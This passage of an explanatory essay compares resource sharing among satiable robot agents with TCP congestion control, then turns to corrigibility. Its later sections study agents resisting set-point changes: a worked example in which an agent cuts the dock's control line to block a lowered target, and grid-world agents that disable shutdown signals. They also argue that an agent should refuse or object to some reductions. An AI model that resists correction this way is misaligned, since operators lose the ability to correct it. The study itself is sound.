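| Agent keeps 10 | 4.5 | 18 |

An agent's average drive is 4.5 points lower if it keeps its old target, whatever the other agent does. But if both keep their old targets, each has an average drive of 18, compared with 9 if both lower them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that cared only about survival would have no reason to keep its old target, because its own choice doesn't affect its chance of surviving. It is sure to survive if the other agent lowers its target and has an even chance if the other doesn't.

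An agent that keeps its old target gets more than 7 units only when it arrives first, which is half the time. A penalty for taking more than 7 units must therefore exceed 9 points, twice the average saving, to make lowering the better choice in every case. Whoever applies the penalty has to see how much each agent takes, because an agent can announce a target of 7 and still take 10.

Repeated dealings can replace the penalty. Suppose each agent keeps its set point at 7 as long as the other does, and otherwise goes back to 10 for good. Cheating then saves 4.5 points today and adds 9 on every later day, so it brings no net gain if each day counts at least a third as much as the day before. This calculation assumes an agent left with 4 units can restart the next morning. If failure is permanent, the victim can't retaliate and the cheat has all 14 units to itself. With a supply of 15 or more,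 the victim would survive and its threat to go back to 10 would be credible.

A designer of both agents can avoid the game by lowering both set points at once. This is more reliable than making the agents promise to take less, because an agent that promises to take 7 units still has a set point of 10. If its set point is lowered to 7, it has no use for the other 3 units.

### How computers share a link

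Computers on the internet face a similar problem when they send more data than a link can carry. In the mid-1980s, the internet suffered congestion collapse. *Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000) explains that computers kept resending packets that were still on their way or had already arrived, so the links carried less and less useful data. Beginning in 1986, Van Jacobson developed rules that make senders slow down when packets go missing. These rules became part of TCP, the internet's main protocol for delivering data reliably.

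Senders can't use the proportional rule, because none of them knows the link's capacity or how much the others need. In *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, Chiu and Jain (1989) asked what senders could achieve with a single bit of information telling them all whether the link is overloaded. They proposed additive increase and multiplicative decrease. Each sender adds a fixed amount to its rate when there is room, and multiplies its rate by a fixed fraction, such as a half, when the link is overloaded.

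Suppose the capacity is 14 and two senders start at rates of 10 and 2. Each adds 1 to its rate until their total exceeds the capacity, then each halves its rate. Chiu and Jain measure fairness by squaring the total rate and dividing it by the product of the number of senders and the sum of their squared rates. The result is 1 when all rates are equal.

| Step | Rates | Total | Gap | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
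| Start | 10, 2 | 12 | 8 | 0.69 |
| After two increases | 12, 4 | 16 | 8 | 0.80 |
| After halving | 6, 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.80 |
| After four increases | 10, 6 | 16 | 4 | 0.94 |
| After halving | 5, 3 | 8 | 2 | 0.94 |
| After four increases | 9, 7 | 16 | 2 | 0.98 |
| After halving | 4.5, 3.5 | 8 | 1 | 0.98 |

Equal increases leave the gap between the senders' rates unchanged but make it smaller relative to the rates. Halving both rates halves the gap and keeps their ratio the same. If the senders subtracted a fixed amount, the gap would stay at 8. If they multiplied their rates for both increases and decreases, the ratio would stay at five to one. Chiu and Jain prove that, among simple linear rules that use only this one bit, additive increase with multiplicative decrease reaches equal shares fastest.

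Satiable agents could use the same method, with each agent no longer increasing once it reaches its set point. With 24 units, both would reach 10 and stay there. With 14, they would end up rising together from 4 to 8 and halving again. If each step lasted a day, both would fail at 4, so the steps have to be short enough for the agents' reserves to cover the low points. Over a full cycle, each agent would average about 5.8 units a day, compared with 7 under the proportional rule, because the agents don't know the supply. A smaller cut would waste less but close the gap between the agents more slowly. CUBIC, a widely used version of TCP, reduces a sender's window (the amount of data it may have in transit) to 0.7 of its previous size.

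Chiu and Jain assume that all senders get the same signal and react in step. *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms* (Gorinsky and Vin, 2002) calls uniform feedback unrealistic, and Chiu and Jain themselves warn that convergence isn't guaranteed when delays differ greatly. The best rule also depends on the routers and on how lost packets are recovered. In simulations, *Exploring Congestion Control* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002) found that multiplicative decrease was clearly best with simple routers and older recovery methods. With newer routers and recovery methods, subtracting a fixed amount often delivered as much data or more, and the routers could make the shares fair.

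### Senders that do not back off

Floyd reports a simulation in which three senders that backed off shared a link with one that didn't. The fourth sender's data then had to pass through a second link with 9% of the shared link's capacity.

| Rate of the sender that ignores congestion | Its data delivered | Data delivered for the other three | Total delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
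| 8.8 | 8.4 | 87.1 | 95.5 |
| 26.3 | 8.4 | 64.5 | 72.8 |
| 65.7 | 8.4 | 28.5 | 36.8 |
| 131.5 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 10.7 |

Above a rate of about 9%, the aggressive sender gained nothing by sending more, but the others lost almost everything because they kept making room for packets that never reached their destination.

Routers can limit this damage. In simulations reported in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* (Floyd and Fall, 1998), a router that served the four senders in turn held the aggressive one to about 25% of the link. When three of the four ignored congestion and shared the narrow second link, useful traffic fell to 35% of normal even with turn-taking, and to 10% without it. Floyd and Fall therefore want routers to identify and restrict heavy senders that don't back off, which would give developers a reason to write programs that do. They also discuss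 charging for use, but doubt that providers could introduce effective prices fast enough to rely on them alone.

A program can also take more than its share while obeying the rule on every connection. Floyd notes that some web browsers opened several connections to the same place, each counted as a separate sender. Satiable agents could do the same by running copies of themselves, so a dock should count owners or machines instead of requests.

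On real links, a sender that lowers its demand alone loses a measurable share of capacity. *TCP ROCCET* (2025) describes a defensive variant of CUBIC that got less than 30% of a link when it competed with a single sender using BBRv3. BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, estimates a link's capacity instead of waiting for lost packets. It carries about 40% of internet traffic, according to *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025).

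BBR has taken far more than an equal share in some tests. *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* describes cases in which one BBR sender took 40% of a link against as many as 16 conventional senders, when an equal share would have been about 6%. Sarpkaya and colleagues found that the result depended on the version and the router. Version 1 took more than its share when the router could store little waiting data, and less when it could store a lot. Version 2 took less than its share in both cases.

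An aggressive method need not take over completely. *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* (Mishra, Tiu and Leong, 2022) models the choice between BBR and CUBIC as a game between websites that want speed. BBR's advantage shrinks as more websites adopt it, until neither choice is better. The resulting mix, like that of Hawks and Doves, is stable without any agreement. The model assumes that data take equally long to travel between every sender and receiver.

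### Why most senders still back off

Theory suggests that selfish senders should have abandoned congestion control. Akella, Seshan and colleagues found in *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* that selfish behaviour would have been reasonably efficient with an older version of TCP but very inefficient with newer ones. According to *Near Rationality and Competitive Equilibria in Networked Systems*, selfish users of one of the newer versions would turn congestion control off.

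One possible reason they don't is that a single sender among many would gain very little. With only two robots at a dock, the gain is larger, since keeping the old target cuts a robot's average drive from 9 to 4.5.

Another explanation is that senders deal with each other repeatedly. *On incremental deployability* (2018) gives an example in which one sender gets 90 units by ignoring congestion while the other backs off and gets 10, but each gets only 15 if both ignore it. *Architectural innovation* (2012) argues that backing off can be stable if senders punish cheaters by no longer backing off, whereas unconditional cooperation invites exploitation. This may describe large companies better than ordinary users, who rarely know what rule their computers follow. Most of them use their operating system's default setting, which is close to having a common designer.

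The designer of a shared resource can also influence agents that other people built. Shenker's *Making Greed Work in Networks* assumes that users are selfish and that a central authority controls only the switches. The outcome then depends heavily on how the switches divide their capacity. Similarly, a dock that never gives a robot more than 7 units removes the advantage of keeping a target of 10, even if the dock can't change the robot's program.

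### Raising the targets again

Electricity companies already change set points during shortages. In some programmes, customers let their supplier turn an air conditioner's thermostat up by a few degrees on hot afternoons, usually in return for a payment and with the right to override the change. Many homes each give up a little comfort, and the grid avoids an overload. When the programme ends, however, all the air conditioners may start cooling at the same time and create a new peak, so suppliers often stagger the return to normal. If small reductions are not enough, grid operators may cut power to districts in turn, which is closer to triage.

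Two robots that return to 10 at the same moment can cause a similar problem. If the supply has recovered only to 18 units, each should aim for 9. The proportional rule gives this result as long as the dock calculates each new target from the original set points.

If the dock calculates the factor from the current targets instead of the original ones, the targets can only fall. Suppose the dock has lowered both to 7 and the supply then drops to 12. The current total need is 14, so the factor is 0.86 and both targets fall to 6. When the supply returns to 20, it exceeds the current need of 12, so the factor stays at its limit of 1. The agents keep aiming for 6 although there is enough for both to have 10. The dock therefore has to store the original targets. An expiry date on every reduction would protect the agents if the dock broke down. Additive increase also avoids this problem, because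 the agents keep testing whether there is room for more.

### Who may change a set point?

If a rival could lower an agent's set point to 4, the rival could take the rest of the supply without opposition. An agent therefore needs to accept changes to its set point from some sources and refuse them from others. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* suggests that several homeostatic agents would probably need a hierarchy of authority, with audits that hold those at the top responsible for unsafe actions by those below them.

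The operator of a shared dock could be allowed to apply the published factor, but not to choose a target for each robot or lower any target below a survival minimum. Every owner could then check the calculation using the supply and the original set points. Without such limits, an operator with 14 units could give its own robot 9 and a competitor's robot 5.

Authority is of little use if the agent resists it. *Corrigibility in AI systems* calls agents corrigible if they have no incentive to manipulate, resist or deceive their operators. Hudson (2025) explains in *Corrigibility Transformation* that most goals create such an incentive, because an agent is less likely to achieve its present goal if it stops pursuing it.

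A satiable agent can serve its present goal by lowering its target in a shortage. If both agents lower theirs, each agent's average drive falls from 18 to 9, so both should accept. An agent should refuse to lower its target alone, because its average drive would rise to 22.5. It should also object to a reduction that lasts too long. Once there is enough for everyone, aiming for 7 instead of 10 adds 9 points of drive a day, as much as the joint reduction removed on each day of the shortage. If the lower targets outlast a ten-day shortage by more than ten days, the agent would have done better without them. A reliable promise to restore the targets therefore gives agents a reason to accept the reduction.

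### Rewarding an agent for accepting

Hudson proposes a reward that removes an agent's incentive to resist a change, even one that conflicts with its current goal. The agent can reject any change without penalty. Its reward for an action is the value it predicts the action would have under its original goal if it rejected the change, whether or not it does. A small bonus for accepting the change then leads it to accept.

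Suppose the bonus is 0.1 and an agent has no units. If it keeps its target, it can reach 10 today, which is worth 100 points. With a target of 7, it would stop at 7 and get 91 points by the original measure. It could also keep the instruction from arriving by cutting the dock's control line, which takes 2 points of effort.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under Hudson's design |
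|---|---|---|
| Accept the lower target | 91 | 100.1 |
| Reject it | 100 | 100 |
| Cut the control line, but be willing to accept | 98 | 98.1 |

An agent with the original goal would cut the line if it couldn't refuse. With Hudson's reward, the agent does best by accepting, because it considers only the reward for its current action and so gains nothing by protecting its goal for later.

Hudson tested the design in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent could disable both a legitimate shutdown signal and an illegitimate one on its way to a goal. Agents trained with the new reward usually disabled only the illegitimate signal, while agents trained in other ways almost never behaved as intended. In the other, picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a change of goal. Agents trained with the new reward came closest to the intended behaviour. A large bonus for accepting changes also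 worked fairly well, but agents trained with it often passed up ripe fruit beside them to trigger the change. A satiable agent with too large a bonus might likewise cause shortages so that the dock would lower its target.

Hudson has not shown that the method works on large language models, and the method does not ensure that the new target is a good one. An agent that accepts every legitimate instruction will accept a target of 4.67 and fail, so the dock's rule has to include the survival floor.

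### Are satiable agents easier to change?

Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that homeostatic agents should accept new set points more readily than maximisers do. They are designed for targets that may change, so they have less reason to make long plans around the present ones. Once they reach their set points, they also have no strong incentive to prevent new tasks. Pihlakas would still allow an agent to offer a few honest counterarguments.

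The running example supports part of this. In times of plenty, lowering a target from 10 to 9 adds only 1 point a day by the original measure, while lowering it to 7 adds 9. If the agent has several needs and one is changed, it can still satisfy the others. A maximiser with a single goal could lose everything it values if somebody replaced that goal.

But small stakes don't guarantee that an agent will accept a change. If cutting the control line takes 2 points of effort and prevents a month of lower targets, an agent that plans ahead will cut it. An agent that reacts only to its current drive won't, but it also can't prepare for a shortage. And an agent in a shortage hasn't reached its set point, so the argument that it has no strong incentive to resist doesn't apply when a dock would most need to lower its target.

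Pihlakas acknowledges that the details still need to be worked out and tested. Changes to set points are not among the stated themes of Pihlakas's benchmarks. Hudson's experiments tested changes of goal, but not with satiable agents. A direct test would let trained satiable agents block a reduction in their target by accepting a small penalty. It would compare how often they did so when supply was plentiful, during a shortage they faced alone, and during a shortage in which every agent's target fell.
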